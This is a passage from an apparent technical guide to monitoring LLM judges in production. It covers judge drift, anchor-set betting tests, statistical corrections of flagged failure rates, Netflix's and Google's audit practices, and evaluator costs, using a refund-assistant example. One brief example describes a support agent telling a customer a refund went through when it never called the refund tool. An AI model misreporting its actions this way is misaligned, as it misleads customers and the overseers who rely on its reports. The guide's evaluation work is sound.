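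Gemma's average shift was small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A team can't correct for this by adding a constant to the old scores, because the right constant depends on how good the outputs are, which is what the monitor is supposed to measure.

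Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version of a judge. The team first checks whether the new version still separates good outputs from bad ones, and rejects it if not. It then checks whether the ranking of outputs has changed by more than it would if one version were re-run. If so, the team should keep the old judge or re-score past outputs with the new one. If only the average score has moved, the team can adjust for the shift. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but applied them unchanged to two upgrades of commercial models.

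One of these showed that a small selected set is better for detecting a change than for measuring its size. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 selected proposals but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. For Gemma, the selected set exaggerated the shift instead. Two of the three open-weight upgrades were more lenient, which contradicts the common belief that newer judges are stricter.

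### Li's anchor method

All of this assumes someone knows there is a new version to test. Li designed a method for judges that may change unannounced. It uses an anchor set, a collection of outputs that people score once and the judge re-scores regularly. The team sets aside perhaps 200 outputs at the start and never changes them or their human scores. While the monitor runs, it draws one anchor at random after every few live conversations and sends it to the current judge.

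For each re-scored anchor, the program calculates how far the judge is from the human label. With all scores between 0 and 1, it rescales the gap so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

When g is 0.5, the judge and the human agree exactly. The baseline is the average of g over the whole anchor set at the start. The test is whether g later moves away from this baseline, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people. A consistently harsh judge just has a baseline below 0.5. The refund assistant can't affect g, because its new replies never enter the anchor set.

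To decide when g has moved, Li uses a betting test. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each re-scoring, that the judge has become stricter. The gambler's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline − g))

Here λ is the size of the bet. The program sets it using only earlier results, betting more when past gaps have consistently been in one direction, and caps it so that wealth can't fall below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals the baseline on average and the game is fair, so the gambler can get rich only by luck. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below the baseline and the wealth grows. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using (g − baseline) instead.

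Suppose λ is 1.5 and every g is 0.05 below the baseline, as happens when the judge scores 0.10 lower than before. Each re-scoring multiplies the wealth by 1.075, so the gambler passes $100 after 64 anchors. Real gaps vary, so reaching $100 usually takes longer.

By Ville's inequality, the chance of multiplying the starting money by 100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long the game lasts. The team can therefore check the wealth after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above that limit. Li runs two bets for each rubric, so five rubrics need ten bets. With an alarm at $100, the chance that any of the ten ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

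### How the method reaches a verdict

The program runs a similar betting test on the live conversations to detect a fall in quality. To save money, it has a cheap judge score every conversation and a stronger, more expensive judge score a sample. It uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's, and it uses the anchors to monitor the stronger judge.

The program combines the two alarms using a guard window of W conversations:

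- The verdict is "none" if neither test has raised an alarm.
- It is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm or no more than W conversations after it.
- It is "system" if the quality alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W conversations.

The window gives the anchor alarm time to go off, because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores and may set off the quality alarm first. If both alarms go off within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the assistant has also got worse, because Li considers the quality alarm unreliable once the judge has changed. The team then has to set a new baseline and test the assistant again.

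Only one of the two possible errors has a mathematical limit. If the assistant changes and the judge doesn't, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10% with Li's settings. The chance of wrongly attributing a change in the judge to the assistant has no such limit and depends on which alarm goes off first.

### What Li's tests found

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human scores. HelpSteer2 contains replies from AI assistants, scored on five rubrics. TL;DR contains summaries of online posts, scored on four rubrics. Li used 1,498 items from each dataset. Each run had 1,200 items in sequence, with the change after item 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times with different random draws. In the main setup, the strong judge scored 30% of the items, and the monitor re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

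The first test replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge's scores were 0.02 to 0.07 higher on the 0-to-1 scale for eight of the nine rubrics, and 0.008 lower for the ninth, correctness on HelpSteer2. The method returned "judge" in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and "none" in the other ten TL;DR runs. The median delay on HelpSteer2 was about 500 items, which is six hours of traffic for a shop with 2,000 conversations a day. Two of the 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 were probably false alarms from before the change, since Li gives a detection rate of 97% in another comparison that appears to exclude early alarms.

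Li never saw a "system" verdict in this test, but we can learn little about the method from that. The quality test reacts only to falling scores, and the new judge was more lenient, so it had almost no chance of setting off the alarm.

In a second, harder test, Li kept the same judge model but instructed it to score more strictly and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. Most scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2, and all fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, which was enough to set off false quality alarms. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge" in 120 runs per dataset.

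| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Attribution was more accurate on TL;DR because the larger shift triggered the anchor alarm sooner. In half of these runs, Li had also made the system worse, and counted "judge" as the correct answer. The figures therefore show that the method seldom attributes a change in the judge to the system alone. The method isn't designed to detect both changes at once, and the figures aren't evidence that it can.

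The method was less reliable at detecting a decline in the system alone. When Li lowered quality on one rubric for one topic, the method correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It returned "none" in most of the remaining runs and "judge" in two runs on each dataset.

### Too few anchors

The method fails if the anchors are re-scored too slowly. In one comparison, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, re-scoring one after every 20 items. Although only the judge had changed, the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring after every fifth item, it made this error in no runs on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR.

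The sparse anchors usually detected the change, but only after about 420 items, compared with 120 for the frequent ones. By then the quality alarm had gone off and the guard window, 50 items in this test, had closed. Making the quality test more sensitive worsens the problem. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, the method wrongly attributed 3% of changes in the judge to the system under the least sensitive quality test and 33% under the most sensitive. A team that uses a more sensitive quality test therefore has to re-score anchors more often or wait longer before accepting a "system" verdict.

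### False alarms from repeated testing

A simpler plan is to compare the latest anchor scores with the baseline using an ordinary z-test, which raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Li ran this test after every re-scored anchor. On sequences where nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR.

The 5% limit applies to a single test run at a time chosen in advance. If the team tests repeatedly and reacts to the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. With 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%. Li's sequences allowed many more tests, but successive tests shared most of their data, so the risk grew more slowly.

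Li calls this the industry's default practice but cites no survey, so it is unclear how many teams do it. The result isn't evidence against control charts, whose limits allow for repeated checks. Li's comparison included a classical method of that kind, the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations until they pass a threshold. After calibration on unchanged sequences, it raised false alarms in 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The betting test had a false-alarm rate of 3% on both datasets.

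### What the method costs

Li's main setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. Of those 64 percentage points, the cheap judge accounts for 12.5, the strong judge's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. At Li's prices, the shop would pay about $2 a day instead of $3.12. A much cheaper setup, at 21%, missed most declines in the system. These figures leave out the cost of having people label the anchors.

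Many teams wouldn't save anything, because they don't score every conversation with a strong judge. The shop scores only 200 a day. If it kept doing that and also re-scored 40 anchors a day, one for every five conversations scored, its judge bill would rise by 20%. Detecting a shift like the one in Li's first test took about 100 re-scored anchors on HelpSteer2, so the shop would notice one in two or three days.

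### What fixed anchors miss

Li injected every change into a prepared sequence, so the tests don't show how often judges change in production or whether they change abruptly. Li also reused stored scores, with only one per item from each version of the judge, so an anchor drawn twice got the same score both times. A live judge's scores would vary from run to run, which slows detection and makes the baseline slightly wrong. A wrong baseline gives one of the gamblers a small advantage even if the judge never changes, which could eventually cause a false alarm in a monitor that runs for months. Scoring the whole anchor set several times at the start would reduce this error.

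The anchors can reveal only changes that affect outputs like them. If the shop collected its anchors before opening in Brazil, and an update makes the judge harsher on Portuguese, the anchor scores may not change. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even a judge that stays the same may lose its agreement with people because the outputs it has to score have changed. A fixed anchor set can't detect this, because neither the anchors nor the judge has changed.

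A team needs fresh labels to catch this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks judges that assess short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, people label about 300 recent explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority decides. An alert goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, with the standard deviation calculated from the raters' own results. When the explanations are harder to judge, the raters disagree more and the limit loosens. The judges stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial. But a standard deviation based on as few as three raters is very imprecise, so a loose limit could hide some loss of accuracy.

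Human standards can change too. Netflix's experts revise their labelling guidelines when a recurring problem turns up in the weekly reviews, and the revised guidelines apply to both the raters and the judges. Old labels may then no longer be right. Suppose the shop decides that the assistant apologizes too much and tells the judge to penalize excessive apologies. The judge's scores on the anchors will move away from the old human scores and set off the alarm, although the judge is doing what the shop now wants. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically for this reason.

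### Correcting a flagged share

Human labels can also correct the dashboard's figure. The flagged share depends on the true failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false-flag rate, so a team that knows the last two can work backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to the failures of AI systems:

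true failure rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

Suppose the shop's judge flags 728 of 5,600 conversations, or 13%, for giving an unclear explanation. People label 400 randomly chosen conversations and find 40 failures. The judge flagged 34 of these 40, so its sensitivity is 85%. It also flagged 18 of the 360 acceptable conversations, so its false-flag rate is 5%. The corrected failure rate is (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 10%.

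Lee and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes judged results should report this corrected rate, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. In their simulations, 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate nearly always missed the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In the shop's example, the margin is about ±3.1 percentage points for the corrected rate and ±0.9 for the raw 13%. The narrower raw interval doesn't include 10%.

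This precision isn't impressive, since the shop could have ignored the judge and used only its 400 labelled conversations. The 40 failures among them give a failure rate of 10%, with a margin of ±2.9 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based directly on the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of output has to be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the labels alone, even in the most favourable case.

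The correction works even less well for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.1% and the false-flag rate is around 1%, the shop would need about 170,000 labelled acceptable conversations to measure the failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that makes better use of the same labels. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled conversations and subtracts it from the judge's average on the full set:

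corrected rate = flagged share of all conversations − (judge's flagged share − human failure rate, both on the labelled conversations)

In the shop's labelled set, the judge flagged 52 of 400 conversations, or 13%, and people found failures in 10%, so the judge's average error is 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from 13% gives a corrected rate of 10% again, now with a margin of ±2.5 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this method is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled conversations are a random sample of the ones being measured.

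But if the judge is poor, the basic method can be less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the judge's weight, from 0 for a useless judge to nearly 1 for an excellent one. In the shop's example, the best weight is about 0.6.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's flagged share, uncorrected | 13% | ±0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10% | ±3.1 points |
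| Human labels alone | 10% | ±2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with adjusted weight | 10% | ±2.1 points |

### Why a correction goes out of date

These margins apply when the labels come from the same period as the conversations. Labelling 400 conversations every month is expensive, so a team will be tempted to calculate the correction once and keep using it.

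Suppose the true failure rate doubles to 20% while the judge stays the same, so that it flags 21% of conversations. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the old error rates, correctly gives (0.21 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 20%. Subtracting the old average error of 3 points gives 18%, which is too low because the average error depends on the mix of good and bad conversations, and that mix has changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its wider margin of error.

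The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 10% and an update to the judge raises its false-flag rate from 5% to 8%. The flagged share rises from 13% to 15.7%, and the formula with the old rates gives a failure rate of 13.4%. The dashboard shows a 3.4-point rise although the assistant hasn't changed, while the uncorrected share rises by only 2.7 points. The formula divides by (sensitivity − false-flag rate), which enlarges any change in the flagged share, whether it comes from the judge or the assistant. Dividing by 0.80, as here, makes the change 1.25 times as large, but dividing by 0.20 would make it five times as large.

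A judge's error rates can change even if the judge doesn't, because one system's mistakes may be easier to detect than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction increased the error because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, for which the difference between sensitivity and false-flag rate was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9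 points instead of 4.8.

A major update to the refund assistant could cause the same problem as switching from one of these models to the other. The shop would need people to label some of the new version's conversations before it could trust the correction again. A new judge takes less work, because the human labels are still valid. As Fiedler notes, the team can run the new judge on the conversations that people have already labelled. For the shop, this would show that the new false-flag rate is 8%, and the formula would give (0.157 − 0.08) / (0.85 − 0.08), which is 10% again.

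## Choosing and combining evaluators in production

An LLM judge needs regular human labels to stay trustworthy, and these cost far more than the judge. The online shop therefore has a reason to use rules wherever they work, but rules can't cover everything it wants to know about its refund assistant.

### What each kind of evaluator does well

A language-model judge can use a few paragraphs of instructions to score qualities that no short program can check, such as whether a reply is kind, whether an explanation makes sense, or whether the assistant summarized the refund policy faithfully. It can also report problems that nobody thought to list. In the food-ordering system that Zhang, Wang and Lei examined, the judge noted many suspected bugs that its rubric didn't cover.

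A rule checks only what its author thought to check, and each rule takes time to write and test. In return, it costs almost nothing to run, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the code. Arize gives an example in which a judge marks a support agent's reply as helpful because it tells the customer that the refund has gone through. In fact, the agent never called the refund tool, looked at the customer's account or checked the policy. A judge that reads only the message can't detect the missing call, but a short rule that checks the log for it would catch the error every time.

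A judge's written reasoning is a less dependable audit trail than code. *The Stability Trap* (2026) studied judges that check whether an AI system has followed its instructions, using two examples from human resources. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but for instructions that involve counting, the stability of the reasoning was as low as about 19% because the judges made up numbers. The explanation an auditor reads may therefore contain a miscount even when the judge reaches its usual verdict.

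### What practitioners advise and do

Anthropic compares code-based, model-based and human graders in its guide to testing agents. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers in forms its author didn't expect. Models handle nuance and open-ended tasks, but they vary between runs, cost more than code and need to be calibrated against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, models where code isn't enough, and people sparingly, mainly to check the other two.

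The guide also recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the route it took, since agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. For the refund assistant, that is a good reason not to require five tool calls in a fixed order. It still makes sense to check that the assistant verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund, because the shop requires that order.

Most of this advice concerns tests before release, when someone has prepared a correct result for each task. Live conversations have no prepared result, so rules can check fewer properties. The shop can still compare the assistant's messages with its payment records, so code can evaluate much of the refund task.

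In practice, teams mix the methods and rely heavily on people. In LangChain's survey, human review was somewhat more common than LLM judges, and nearly a quarter of the organizations that ran any tests both tested before release and scored live traffic. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results.

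Anthropic describes two companies that combine evaluators differently. Descript, which makes video-editing software, began with manual grading and moved to LLM judges. Its product team defines the criteria, and people periodically recalibrate the judges. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, analyses the code with fixed programs, has other agents try out the apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges for qualities such as following instructions.

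### Google's method for auditing a judge

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google set out in October 2026. The team first tests internal stability by scoring the same outputs several times and calculating the variance. Google treats high variance as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. This test takes little effort and is worth doing, but it measures only run-to-run noise.

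The next part compares the judge with human experts, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The best-known measure of this kind is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose experts find 5 failures in 100 conversations. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. A second judge catches 4 of the 5 failures and wrongly flags 4 good conversations. It also agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.59. Kappa therefore distinguishes the useful judge from the useless one even though their raw agreement is the same.

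Kappa is a poor measure to plot over time, though, because it depends on how common failures are. If the failure rate falls to 1% and the second judge keeps the same error rates, its kappa drops to 0.26. A team that watches for judge drift should track sensitivity and the false-flag rate separately.

Either comparison needs good labels. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends 30 labels from a domain expert rather than 300 from non-experts. This is sensible while a team is still working out its rubric, but 30 labels are too few to measure a judge's accuracy. If the judge agrees with the expert on 27 of 30 conversations, the 95% interval for its true agreement runs from about 74% to 97%.

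Google's third recommendation is to use several judges. One way is to give each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores on other criteria. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate criteria. In one example, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked the reply against that rule alone, but found no violations when it used a long document containing the same rule. Judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list of rules, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules.

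Using a separate prompt for each criterion matters for accuracy, and it also prevents false changes in the trend line. If the shop adds a sixth criterion to a prompt that already has five, the judge may become more lenient on the original five, raising their scores even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Google's alternative is to have at least two different models score each output and to compare their scores, which Google says can reveal deterioration without immediate human review. If one judge's average falls and the other's doesn't, the team knows to investigate. But judges that make the same mistakes will agree even when they are wrong. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

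The team also has to choose how to combine the votes. The right rule depends on which way the judges err, because a rule that reduces one kind of error can worsen the other. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, dealt with judges that passed too many bad outputs. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting an output whenever at least 4 of 14 judges failed it reduced the error to 2.8%. MagicSchool had too many false flags, and Rohlfs and colleagues reduced them by flagging an output only when every run failed it.

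### How Netflix keeps people involved

Netflix uses judges to block bad outputs as well as to measure quality. In its experiments, a language model wrote short explanations of why a title resembled something the viewer had watched. Three judges then passed or failed each explanation, each on one essential criterion. If any judge failed it, the system sent the reason back to the writing model, which could revise the text up to three times before the system dropped it. Kong and colleagues report that the system processed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week and that more than 75% eventually passed.

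A retry loop like this makes the judge's errors matter more. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of bad explanations, and the writing model keeps producing bad ones. Over four independent attempts, the chance that one gets through is 34%. The pass rate after revision is also a poor measure of the writing model, because the loop selects for whatever the judge accepts.

Kong and colleagues suggest instead watching the share of first drafts that pass, and say that a sustained fall points to the writing model rather than judge drift. That doesn't follow from the pass rate alone, since a stricter judge would also pass fewer first drafts. Netflix can tell the two apart because people label a new sample every week. The sample always includes explanations that passed at once, explanations that passed after revision, and explanations that never passed. Without the last group, Netflix couldn't measure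 how many good explanations its judges were rejecting.

If the judges' agreement with people falls too far, a program rewrites the rubric, and a person must approve the new version before it goes live. Netflix keeps the old version so it can switch back. The five-week trial never triggered a rewrite, so automatic rewriting has worked only in offline tests.

Netflix also described the system in a blog post on 14 October 2026, which FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) summarizes in Japanese. In their weekly reading, reviewers still found problems that the agreement figures missed. An explanation could satisfy a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". Reviewers also found comparisons between stand-up comedians who shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Netflix responded by revising its guidelines and adding fixed product rules outside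 the judge, for example to exclude certain kinds of titles from comparisons.

Viewers who saw the explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles and had 0.3% more sessions that ended in watching something. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the trial supports showing explanations but doesn't isolate what the judges contributed.

### Rules first, then a judge

The simplest combined design runs the rules on every conversation and uses a judge for what the rules can't check. Sending the judge only the conversations that pass the rules can distort its average. Suppose the judge gives simple claims an average of 4.2 and complicated claims, which make up 10% of the total, an average of 3.0. The overall average is 4.08. Then an update causes half of the complicated claims to break a rule. Those claims no longer reach the judge, so its average rises to 4.14 even though the assistant got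 worse. Running the judge on a random sample of all conversations, whether or not they pass the rules, avoids this.

In another version, the judge evaluates only the messages that a rule can't. A rule that compares the amount in a message with the refund call might be able to parse "$40" but need the judge for "the full price". Evaluator variance then grows with the share of messages that go to the judge. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good messages and a new writing style raises that share from 2% to 30%, false flags rise from 0.1% to 1.5% of all good messages. The pass rate falls by 1.4 points even though the messages are just as accurate. The team should plot the share that goes to the judge next to the pass rate.

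Some teams also let one serious failure override every other score. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests AI systems that support people caring for relatives. A system passes only if it scores at least 70% and never triggers an automatic failure, such as giving medical advice or ignoring an explicit mention of suicide. This prevents a warm tone from making up for dangerous advice. But if a language model decides whether the failure occurred, one false flag reduces a good score to zero. If four such checks each wrongly flagged 1% of good conversations, about 4% of good conversations would get a zero.

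The four systems that Madad tested detected only 11.8% to 44.8% of crises, and Madad concludes that products need fixed rules to route crises to help. The low rates show that these systems can't do this job alone, but they don't show that a rule would do it well. A rule can catch "I want to die" but will probably miss "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this", which is one of Madad's examples of a hidden crisis.

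### Judges that extract facts for a rule to score

The shop can ask a judge to fill in a form with the amount a message promises, the date it is due, and the card it will go to, rather than ask whether the message is accurate. The judge interprets the varied wording of messages, and a program compares its answers with the payment system. Code also does any counting and arithmetic, which avoids the made-up numbers described in *The Stability Trap*.

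The extraction step reintroduces evaluator variance. The judge may read "$40 of your $60" as $60, and a new model version may interpret vague phrases differently. Errors also add up when a rule needs several facts. If the judge extracts each of five facts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get at least one wrong in about 10% of conversations.

These errors are easier to find than a wrong score for overall quality, because each answer is either in the message or not. The team can require an exact quotation with every fact and have the program confirm that the words appear in the message. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "unknown" when it lacks information, which discourages guessing. If the shop stores the extracted facts, it can apply a revised rule to old conversations without calling the judge again. If it changes the judge, it has to repeat the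 extraction on the stored messages.

### Programs that a language model writes once

A language model can also write the checking program. Someone describes the refund policy, the model turns it into code, and a person reviews and tests the result. The shop then runs the code without calling the model. Similarly, in Flynt's GroundEval, software drafts a contract for each task and a person corrects it.

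All the randomness now occurs when the model writes the program. A second attempt might treat a refund of exactly $100 differently or omit partial refunds. Once the team freezes the code, any such mistake stays the same, so it distorts the trend only if the affected cases become more or less common.

The variation comes back if someone regenerates the program. A team that saves only the prompt and has the model write new code each month in effect has an unpinned judge. It should save the code, treat each regeneration as a new version of the rule, and re-score old logs. Having a model write the program also doesn't extend what rules can measure. A program that searches for "sorry" and "I understand" doesn't measure empathy, whether a model or a person wrote it.

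### Evaluators for the refund assistant

The table applies these designs to five properties that the shop cares about.

| Property | Evaluator | Can the shop trust the trend? | Human checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refund is $100 or less | Rule on the refund call | Yes, if the requests are comparable | Review the rule when the policy changes |
| The identity check came before the refund | Rule on the action log | Yes, if the log is complete and the requests are comparable | Read some failures after every software update |
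| The message states the right amount | Judge extracts the amount, rule compares it with the payment record | Mostly, if the extraction error rate stays steady | Check a sample of extractions each month and after any change to the judge |
| The tone is considerate | Pinned judge with this criterion only | Only with an anchor set and recent human labels | Label new conversations regularly and approve every rubric change |
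| New kinds of failure | People reading random conversations, with a judge's notes as leads | No, because nobody has defined what to count | Read conversations every week |

A judge is most useful for scoring tone, but tone is also where its trend is least reliable. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judge models and found that their largest bias was about style, with most favouring text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose. If an update makes the assistant use more bullet points, its tone score may rise for that reason alone. An anchor set won't reveal this, so the shop needs people to rate some of the new messages.

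Reading random conversations works well for finding new kinds of failure that are fairly common. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 3% of conversations, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. For rarer failures, the judge's notes can help the team choose which conversations to read. Once the team understands a new failure, it can write a rule or a separate judge prompt for it and track how often it occurs from then on.

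### What the evaluators cost

Published prices for one judge call differ by a factor of 100. Soumik paid about $0.001 per judgment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. The cheaper model did at least as well, with 71.0% agreement versus 69.5%. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one. Langfuse gives a typical range of $0.01 to $0.10, and Madad's evaluations of whole conversations cost $0.03 to $0.10. The table applies these prices to a 30-day month at the shop, with one call per conversation.

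| Price | 200 conversations a day | All 2,000 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.001 (Soumik, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | $6 | $60 |
| $0.015 (Soumik, Claude Sonnet 4) | $90 | $900 |
| $0.01–0.10 (Langfuse) | $60–600 | $600–6,000 |
| $0.03–0.10 (Madad) | $180–600 | $1,800–6,000 |

Following Google's advice multiplies these figures. Judging each of five criteria with two models takes ten calls per conversation, so the $90 in the second row becomes $900. At Netflix, writing, judging and revising explanations cost a few thousand dollars a week in total, or on the order of a cent per explanation.

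Human reviewers cost much more. A reviewer who takes five minutes per conversation and earns $30 an hour would cost $2.50 per conversation. If the shop copied Netflix and had three people label each of 300 conversations a week, it would pay $2,250 a week to check a judge that costs about $21 at Claude Sonnet 4's price. AICET reduced its largest error further, to 1.2%, with a statistical correction based on human labels, but the labelling took about 200 hours, which would cost $6,000 at the same wage. The shop would more realistically label a few hundred conversations at a time, with one reviewer for most of them, and accept wider margins of error.

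A rule's main cost is the upfront work of writing and testing it. Two days of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour comes to $1,600. The rule would recover that in about 18 months if it replaced a judge that costs $90 a month, and in less than two months if it replaced one that scores every conversation for $900 a month. It may save more on human labels than on judge calls, since a single round of 640 labels at $2.50 each also costs $1,600.
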